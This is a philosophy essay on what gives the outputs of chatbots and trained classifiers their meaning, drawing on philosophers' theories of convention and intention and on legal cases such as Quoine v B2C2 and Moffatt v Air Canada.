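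Calling the outputs meaningless also makes them harder to criticise. Most people would say that ChatGPT printed a falsehood when it told Guinzburg that it was reading her essays. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, the string was not false, and we can say at most that it would have been false if a person had written it. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome. They also worry that the same reasoning would make the meaning of much human speech an illusion.

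### The doctor who points at the wrong room

Stone and Stojnić use an example to show that literal meaning can differ from what a speaker intends. A doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medicine at six o'clock. He believes she is in Room 9, but she has swapped rooms with Jane. It is five o'clock, but his watch stopped at four. He points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven.

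The nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions, because his sentence was about Jane and seven o'clock, even though he meant Mary and six o'clock. If a sentence had meaning only when it matched what the speaker had in mind, he would have said nothing meaningful, and neither of them would accept that.

In another example, the doctor means to remind his child about a school test but accidentally sends the message, "Don't forget the test at 4pm", to the nurse, who gives a patient a medical test. Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to call the meaning she found an illusion. This case is less convincing. If the post office delivers a card saying "I miss you" to the house next door, the neighbour hasn't been told that somebody misses her. Perhaps the nurse just misread a message about a school test.

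In both examples, the accident happens to someone who has many intentions. The doctor intended to speak English and to talk about the patient in the room he was pointing at, and Jane was that patient. Someone who thinks meaning requires intentions could say that his words referred to Jane because of this intention, despite his intention to talk about Mary. The case would then show that one intention can override another, and we could learn little from it about a system that has no intentions.

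Slips of the tongue are better evidence that conventions are enough. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." Stone and Stojnić note that he would lose the point, because he said something false about rats. He never intended to use the word "rats", but he did intend to speak English, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye could argue that this general intention connected the word to its English meaning.

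The slip therefore supports part of Stone and Stojnić's conclusion. It suggests that once a word belongs to English, it has its English meaning even if the speaker didn't intend to use that word. The speaker's general intention may still be what makes it an English word. A chatbot's words would have to count as English for some other reason, most plausibly the model's history with English text.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, gives the example of uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, aware only that it consists of a noun and a verb. A listener could still call what he said true or false, because in Swahili it means that the dog barks. Green uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's term "phatic act" for uttering words in this way, as words of a language with a certain grammar. He thinks language models perform phatic acts because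 they are sensitive to grammar. If dust happened to settle in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka", grammar would have had no influence on it, and Green says there would be no words there.

Grammar alone doesn't make "Mbwa anabweka" Swahili. A program could make up syllables, sort them into its own nouns and verbs, and print the same string by chance. The string would follow a grammar but wouldn't be about dogs. Austin's definition also requires the words to belong to a certain vocabulary, and a word belongs to the vocabulary of Swahili because of how Swahili speakers have used it.

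Stone and Stojnić compare a chatbot with a chess program, which makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. Its moves are real because people established the game and designed the program to play by its rules. In the same way, they say, a chatbot can act in accordance with the conventions of English without taking part in them as a person does.

### Words that people keep in use

Two books from the 1980s, one by Gareth Evans and one by Ruth Millikan, explain how a word can already have a meaning before a given speaker uses it. Evans thought that each name belongs to a naming practice, which includes a shared body of information about the name's bearer. People he called producers have dealings with the bearer and can add to this information, while consumers, such as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today, only draw on it.

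The name "Ben Nevis" still has producers, people who deal with the mountain itself. Surveyors measured it again in 2016, and its official height changed from 1,344 to 1,345 metres. Consumers who have never seen the mountain can use its name and repeat the new figure. A language model trained only on text could be a consumer too. If it prints 1,344 metres, its information is out of date, but the sentence is about the mountain the surveyors measured.

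This allows a chatbot's words to refer while the chatbot still depends on people. If nobody visited or measured anything again, a model could go on using the names of mountains, but the practices would no longer be updated as the world changed. A system connected to a surveying instrument might also be a producer, so the difference isn't a fixed one between people and machines.

However, Evans still thought a speaker must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several people can share a name. To apply his account to a system without intentions, we need something else to determine which practice its use of a name belongs to. The lender's records can do this for a customer called Muhammad, and the conversation can often do it for a famous boxer. If neither does, the name may not stand for anyone in particular.

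Millikan's theory gives individual intentions a smaller role. She thinks people keep using a word because it does something useful for both speakers and listeners. Speakers tell others about rain because it helps them when others bring umbrellas, and listeners keep responding because doing so usually keeps them dry. This useful effect is the word's stabilising function. A particular use of "rain" has that function because of the word's history, whatever the speaker has in mind. It can also fail to perform that function, as when someone lies about the weather.

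To explain content, Millikan's account also needs the idea that signs help their users by corresponding to conditions in the world. A bee's dance helps other bees find nectar because its features correspond to the nectar's location. Similarly, the sentence "It is raining" helps listeners by corresponding to the weather, and it is false if the sky is clear.

An ant that traces "rain" in the sand isn't reproducing the word, so its trail doesn't have the word's function, which is to inform people about rain. A chatbot prints "rain" because people used the word in similar contexts, and they used it there because it informed their listeners. The word's function therefore helps explain the chatbot's output, though less directly than it explains a person's speech. A child who says "rain" and gets her umbrella has a reason to use the word again, whereas a chatbot gains nothing from its reader's response.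 But its users do benefit, and they would soon stop using a chatbot that printed "rain" when it was sunny.

Wheeler, by contrast, attributes the function to the whole language model and traces it to the designers' intentions. If words have functions of their own, a model can print a meaningful sentence about Shakespeare even if its designers wanted it only to measure how probable sentences are.

### Meaning that belongs to a community

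On the convention view, ordinary literal meaning comes from a speech community and doesn't require any individual's intention. Green gives the example of "beg the question", which once meant only to assume what is in dispute. For a while, people who used it to mean "raise the question" were making a mistake. So many people used it that way that the phrase now has both meanings, and the change didn't depend on any particular speaker.

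A language may still need people with intentions, even if it doesn't need an intention behind each sentence. On the standard account of conventions, which Stone and Stojnić mention, people keep a convention going by intentionally coordinating with one another. Similarly, a machine can strike a pound coin while nobody is thinking about it, and the coin is worth a pound because people generally accept such coins. But there would be no money if people had never intended to pay for anything.

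A chatbot's meaningful sentences therefore have derived content, because they depend on people's practices. The community settles what "Madrid", "capital" and "Portugal" mean, and given those meanings, "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" is false. But the community leaves gaps that individuals can fill. English has no convention that "Bertha" stands for an oven in Mina's bakery, so Mina had to supply one.

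New names are therefore the hardest case for the convention view. Stone and Stojnić argue that even these don't depend on what the speaker had in mind. They imagine a game in which a friend disguises a historical figure by telling a story about "Marion Starlight". The friend is thinking of Paul Barras, a politician of the French Revolution, but gets the facts wrong, and the story fits Robespierre instead. Stone and Stojnić think the story is about Robespierre. But many players would say that the friend had described Barras badly, and would accept "Barras" as the right answer. So this example doesn't show that facts alone can give a new name its bearer.

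The convention view also doesn't identify anyone who means something by an AI system's words. Pepp, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, distinguishes meaning that comes from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words from meaning that comes from the language they use. She argues that a language model's words really do have meaning, but only of the second kind, while people's words have both.

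Leighton makes a related distinction between responding to norms and owning them. A chatbot that prints "The capital of France is Lyon" may correct itself when a user objects, and Leighton counts this as taking part in linguistic practice. But the chatbot doesn't treat the sentence as a commitment that others can hold it to.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to invite her colleague Tom to dinner, and it prints "Tom is certainly memorable." If a friend had written this, the friend would probably have been hinting that Tom was bad company. The chatbot's sentence has the same literal meaning, and it is true if people tend to remember Tom. But if the chatbot has no communicative intentions, nobody has hinted at anything, and the user can't complain that anyone warned her against Tom if he turns out to be charming. She could still use the sentence to hint at the same thing herself by forwarding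 it to her husband.

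## Cases in which the candidate sources disagree

Most of the time, it makes no practical difference whose understanding gives an output its meaning. A chatbot's developers, its user and other English speakers all take "Madrid is the capital of Spain" the same way. We can learn more about what each of them contributes from cases in which they understand an output differently.

### A credit score and three kinds of risk

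The main example in Cappelen and Dever's book is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which a bank uses to decide on mortgages. Lucie applies online and gives the bank access to her finances and social media accounts. SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550 out of 1,000. The bank counts this as very poor and rejects her without anyone looking at her application. She wants to know what makes "550" on a screen an assessment of her creditworthiness. Later in the book, the output is "high risk" instead of a number.

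Looking inside the network doesn't help her. SmartCredit started as a general network, and the bank explains that with other training data it could have learned to assess people's political affiliation or favourite films. It assesses credit because the developers trained it on millions of old cases that human assessors had scored.

Cappelen and Dever base their answer on Kripke's account of names, which doesn't fit SmartCredit directly. The system never picked anything out and named it "high risk", and it doesn't intend to use the label as anyone else did. They propose that training can take the place of naming. On their account, the label stands for high risk because training rewarded the network for matching the cases that people had marked as high risk and penalised it for missing them.

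This gives a central role to whoever marked the cases, but it doesn't settle whether their intentions matter or only their marks. In one of the book's examples, a programmer named Pat marks past borrowers who defaulted as high risk, and by mistake also marks three who repaid. If the label stands for whatever the marked people have in common, it stands for being high risk or being one of those three, so SmartCredit's verdict against the three would be correct. If it stands for what Pat meant to mark, the verdict would be wrong. Her intention gives the better result, since a marking mistake shouldn't make a wrong verdict right. It also helps with the imaginary borrowers she invents as extra training cases, because they never repaid or defaulted.

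Suppose that, unlike in the book, people disagree about what "risk" means at Lucie's bank. The developers wanted SmartCredit to find people who would default, meaning stop repaying for good, at any time during a 25-year mortgage. The assessors marked people as high risk if they had fallen three months behind in the first two years. The loan officers who read the output think it warns them about people on whom the bank will lose money even after selling the house. All three groups count a chance above 10% as high.

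| Applicant | Chance of falling behind early (assessors) | Chance of default (developers) | Chance of a loss to the bank (loan officers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucie, a freelance musician who usually catches up | 30% | 6% | 1% |
| Omar, whose income will drop when he retires | 4% | 20% | 2% |
| Priya, who has large debts and wants an overpriced flat | 25% | 18% | 14% |

Because SmartCredit learned from the assessors' marks, it prints "high risk" for Lucie and Priya and "low risk" for Omar. It is right about all three by the assessors' standard, wrong about Lucie and Omar by the developers' standard, and wrong about Lucie by the loan officers' standard.

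Cappelen and Dever's account favours the assessors here, since the people they marked had all fallen behind early, and that is what the assessors meant to mark. But suppose the developers had asked them to mark defaulters, and the assessors had meant to do so but used early arrears as a shortcut. The label would then probably stand for default, and Lucie's rejection would be an error caused by careless marking.

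The loan officers' understanding has the weakest claim to determine what the label means. The training had nothing to do with house prices, so they would learn little about the bank's losses by reading the label their way. It seems more natural to say that they have misunderstood it.

Lucie also reads the output, in a letter that says she is "high risk". In ordinary English, this means roughly that she may well not repay as agreed, which fits both the assessors' understanding and the developers'. So English leaves the exact meaning open, as it did with "quite tall", and the bank hasn't specified it in any way that Lucie could know about.

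What a label stands for can also depend on the formula that measures success in training. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit is often confidently wrong about people who speculate in bitcoin, and they compare two theories of what its label stands for. On both theories, it stands for the simplest property that fits the marked cases well, but one measures fit by squaring each error and the other by taking logarithms, as in next-word prediction. If a borrower really is high risk, lowering the program's estimate of that chance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the squared penalty by less than 2% but the logarithmic penalty by 50%. The label might therefore stand for high risk on one theory, and for being either a bitcoin speculator or a high-risk borrower of another kind on the other.

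They would choose the theory that lets people learn more from the label, and which theory does that depends partly on the bank. If the bank never lends to bitcoin speculators, "high risk" may be the better reading, because it gives a good reason to refuse Lucie, who doesn't speculate. If the bank does lend to speculators, the mixed property may be better, because it at least classifies them correctly. So two banks with identical copies of SmartCredit could get outputs with different meanings because only one of them has a rule about bitcoin. This is easier to accept for a number in a bank's files than for a letter to Lucie, who doesn't know the bank's rules.

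### A drinks machine moves to Panama

The loan officers' misunderstanding of SmartCredit's label didn't change what it meant, but sometimes a new use does change what a device's states mean. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988), Dennett imagines taking the American drinks machine to Panama. A Panamanian quarter-balboa triggers the same internal state as a US quarter, so in the United States it fools the machine as a slug does. In Panama, the quarter-balboa is the right coin, and Dennett says US quarters now count as slugs, although the machine's mechanism hasn't changed.

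If the American designers' intention permanently determined what the machine's internal states mean, every drink it sold for a quarter-balboa would be sold in error. The new owner, who makes a living from these sales, would probably disagree. By his standard, the machine makes a mistake only if it accepts something other than a quarter-balboa. The machine has no training data, and most customers have no view about its internal states, although one who pays with a leftover US quarter might think the machine was wrong to accept it.

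Most people would probably side with the owner. He has a better claim than the loan officers because the machine does what he wants well, and he may have bought it for that reason. Also, nobody in Panama still relies on it to detect US quarters, whereas the bank's developers and assessors still have their own views about what SmartCredit's label means.

In reality, Panama uses US dollars alongside its own coins, so the machine's owner would probably accept either coin. The machine's state would then mean something like "acceptable 25-cent coin", and accepting either would not be a mistake. The state's content then depends even more on the owner, who decides how many kinds of coin count as right, as well as which ones.

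The owner can change what this state stands for by adopting the machine for his own purposes, but he can't change what words mean that way. Suppose the machine has a display that shows "US quarter accepted" whenever it goes into this state. A customer in Panama who inserts a quarter-balboa reads a false sentence, even though the machine has correctly detected the coin its owner wants. To correct the sentence, the owner has to replace the display.

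### A trade at 250 times the market price

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is about a price that triggered trades before anyone had looked at it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone. The software based its prices on other traders' orders. In case there were too few, Boonen programmed it to add an invented price, and for sales of ether he eventually settled on 10 bitcoins per ether.

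In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that normally supplied its exchange with orders. Orders became scarce, and the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's. They paid about 3,092.5 bitcoins for about 309.3 ether, which would have cost little more than 12 bitcoins at the market price of around 0.04 bitcoins per ether.

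Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued, among other defences, that the customers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew or should have known this. But no one at B2C2 had known about the trades before they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

The majority looked to the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of such a mistake. They considered what he knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades, since someone who discovers a mistake later and leaves the software running could also be exploiting it. They accepted the trial judge's finding that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and rejected Quoine's defence.

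The meaning of the order was a separate, easy question. Boonen had thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at that price, and one of the customers had never imagined trades so far from the market price. But on an exchange, an offer to sell one ether for 10 bitcoins means exactly that, whatever the seller expects or the buyer assumes about the market. The majority held that the customers were mistaken only about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the trades.

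Inside B2C2's software, the number 10 was instead a placeholder that gave the later steps of the calculation a starting value. Boonen alone chose it for this purpose, so his intention determined what the number was for in the program's private list of prices, while the rules of the exchange determined what B2C2 was offering to other traders.

### Software that nobody programmed in detail

The majority framed their test for deterministic software, which they described as always producing the same output from the same input, and as doing just what its programmer programmed it to do, without being able to develop its own responses. Software can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the other. A chatbot that always picks the most probable next word can give the same reply to the same prompt every time, although nobody programmed that reply. A weather program that chooses at random between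 "strong" and "brisk" doesn't always print the same forecast, although its programmer chose both words.

The majority's reasoning seems to depend on Boonen having decided how the software would respond when orders ran out, which is why his knowledge mattered. A chatbot's developers make no such decision about most of its sentences. Even if the chatbot were deterministic, it would be difficult to work backwards from a sentence to what some programmer knew.

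The trial judge expected the law to develop as new kinds of dispute arose, particularly where a computer could be said "to have a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) commented after the trial that the arguments might have been much harder to resolve if the computer had set its own price limits, and that the relevant knowledge could be far harder to find with a team of programmers.

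Jonathan Mance, dissenting on appeal, would have asked what Boonen, or anyone in his position, would have thought if he had known what was actually happening. The answer was fairly clear, because on the morning after the trades Boonen had e-mailed Quoine about a "major" database breakdown. Mance thought that the customers shouldn't be bound by trades that anyone would at once see as the result of a fundamental error. His test could apply to a learned system as easily as to B2C2's software, because it concerns how people would react to a particular trade, whether or not the programmer foresaw it.

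### An airline and its chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) without relying on the programmer's state of mind. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel.

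The people who set the airline's policy wanted customers to apply before they flew. If their intention had given the chatbot's message its meaning, the message would have said that customers had to apply before flying. It would have been true, and Moffatt would have misread it. But an Air Canada employee later wrote to him and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The words could mislead him about the policy only because they meant something different from it.

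Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so it is unclear whether a person wrote the reply in advance or a trained model generated it. If a person wrote it, they may have misunderstood the policy, and if a model generated it, perhaps nobody meant to say it. Either way, "have already travelled" has its ordinary English meaning, which is how Moffatt understood it.

Air Canada's best argument about meaning would have been that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rules, so customers could find them, unlike the delivery firm's secret definition of "free". But a link to more information doesn't tell readers that the reply uses its words in a special sense. The linked page contradicted the reply instead of explaining it, and the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

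Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

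The Moffatt decision has modest legal authority. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, sees it as an incremental step from earlier law about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expects many similar cases to follow.

### Knowledge, liability and meaning

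The judges in Singapore had to decide whether anyone had knowingly taken advantage of a mistake. The tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether an airline had been careless and whether a customer had reasonably relied on its chatbot's reply. So it isn't surprising that they looked to different people. If Moffatt had accused Air Canada of fraud instead of carelessness, the tribunal would have had to ask what somebody at the airline knew, but the chatbot's reply would have meant the same thing.

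Mance gives an example of how far the law can separate meaning from what people have in mind. A buyer and a seller make a contract for new oats, and the seller finds out that the buyer believes it is for old oats. The contract's words still mean new oats, but Mance says the seller can't insist on delivering them, because he knew about the mistake and doing so would be unjust.

These cases are therefore only indirect evidence about what gives an output its meaning. But they show that people with a lot at stake relied on the ordinary meaning of automated outputs without first asking who had intended it. Quoine would have had a much simpler defence if B2C2's order had meant something closer to the market price.

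Judges have to settle what a statute's words mean, and some legislators now use chatbots to draft statutes. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) describes a law that the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, adopted in November 2023. One of the 35 councillors, Ramiro Rosário, had typed a 49-word prompt into ChatGPT and received the full draft within seconds. He revealed this only after the council had passed the law.

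Rabanos and Spaić argue that people can interpret a text like this as law even if no intention lay behind its creation. A defender of intentions could reply that the councillors adopted the text by voting for it, as the tenant adopted the chatbot's letter by signing it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help much if the councillors understood a clause differently, since they all voted for the same words. A judge would then probably have to rely on the words' ordinary meaning in Brazilian law. The same problem arises with laws that people write.

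Another example in their paper is a Massachusetts bill, also drafted with ChatGPT, which includes a clause attributing any errors to the bill's human authors. The clause assigns blame for mistakes but doesn't specify how a judge should read an ambiguous sentence.

### Four ways of settling a conflict

One view of these conflicts is that the same source always determines an output's meaning. Another is that different sources determine different aspects of it. A third is that content is relative to a use, and a fourth is that there is no fact of the matter when the sources disagree. The table applies these views to the four cases, with three versions of the first.

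| View | "High risk" for Lucie | Quarter-balboa in Panama | B2C2's sell order | Air Canada's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The makers always win | False, because default is unlikely | A mistake | 10 bitcoins for one ether | Unknown, because the makers are unknown |
| The owner or deployer always wins | False, because a loss is unlikely | The right coin | 10 bitcoins for one ether | True, because it means "apply before you travel" |
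| Shared conventions always win | Unsettled | No answer | 10 bitcoins for one ether | False |
| Different sources settle different aspects | True, if the assessors settle which risk it means | Unsettled, because two people claim the same aspect | 10 bitcoins for one ether | False |
| Content is relative to an established use | Unsettled until the bank agrees on a use | The right coin | 10 bitcoins for one ether | False |
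| There is no fact of the matter | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

No single source gives a good answer in every case. The makers' intentions give the wrong result for the drinks machine in Panama, and the deployer's intentions would excuse Air Canada by making its false message true. Shared conventions work well for the message and the sell order, but they can't settle what the drinks machine's internal state means, since there is no public language of such states. Relying on readers as a group works no better, because the customers on the exchange would have read B2C2's order as an offer at something like the market price.

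Letting different sources settle different aspects of meaning explains much more, such as the different roles that the number 10 had inside B2C2's software and in its offer to other traders. With SmartCredit, English gives "high risk" its general meaning, and the assessors' marks could settle which kind of risk it refers to. But this division doesn't help when two people have a claim to settle the same aspect. The American designers and the Panamanian owner both have a view about which coin is the right one, and somebody has to decide between them.

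The view that content is relative to a use can decide between the candidate sources, because the machine's established use in Panama is to take quarter-balboas. It can handle the other cases too, provided that a use is a practice that other people can recognise. If a use were whatever the deployer wanted, Air Canada's message would again count as true. But the airline's website had an established use, which was to inform customers about flights and fares in ordinary English, and by that standard the message was false. The airline couldn't have changed this by announcing afterwards that the chatbot was only for entertainment.

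The same words often say different things in different settings, so this need not make meaning too changeable. Cappelen and Dever imagine a public safety system called Lockdown that prints "safe" or "unsafe" depending on local conditions. If it prints "safe" for Albert in Oslo and "unsafe" for Beth in Stockholm, the two outputs don't contradict each other, because each is about the user's own city.

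Relativity to use works best combined with the division of work. The use determines which people and conventions are relevant, and those people and conventions determine the details of the meaning. For example, the use of Air Canada's chatbot explains why English conventions apply to its message, but those conventions still determine what "have already travelled" means. Together the two views handle all four cases, as long as we accept that "high risk" remains partly unsettled at Lucie's bank.

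There may be no fact of the matter about meaning in particular cases, but this can't be true in every case, because Air Canada's message was clearly false. Suppose the drinks machine is on a cruise ship between Miami and Panama, and the owner has never thought about which coins she wants. There may be no fact about whether accepting a quarter-balboa is a mistake, although accepting a worthless slug certainly is. Similarly, Priya is "high risk" whichever understanding we choose, so only cases like Lucie's and Omar's are in doubt.

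Cappelen and Dever think many questions like this have no predetermined answer. In one of their examples, developers train a program to detect cancer, then let it adjust its own categories as it sees new patients. It might learn to correct the doctors' original mistakes, discover a category that is medically more useful than cancer, or drift until it tracks some meaningless combination of blood results. Whether its reports are still about cancer may depend on decisions that people haven't made yet, and Cappelen and Dever suggest that stable ways of interpreting such systems might take a hundred years to develop. In the meantime, a hospital that uses such a program can state on each report whether "cancer" means what its own doctors would diagnose.
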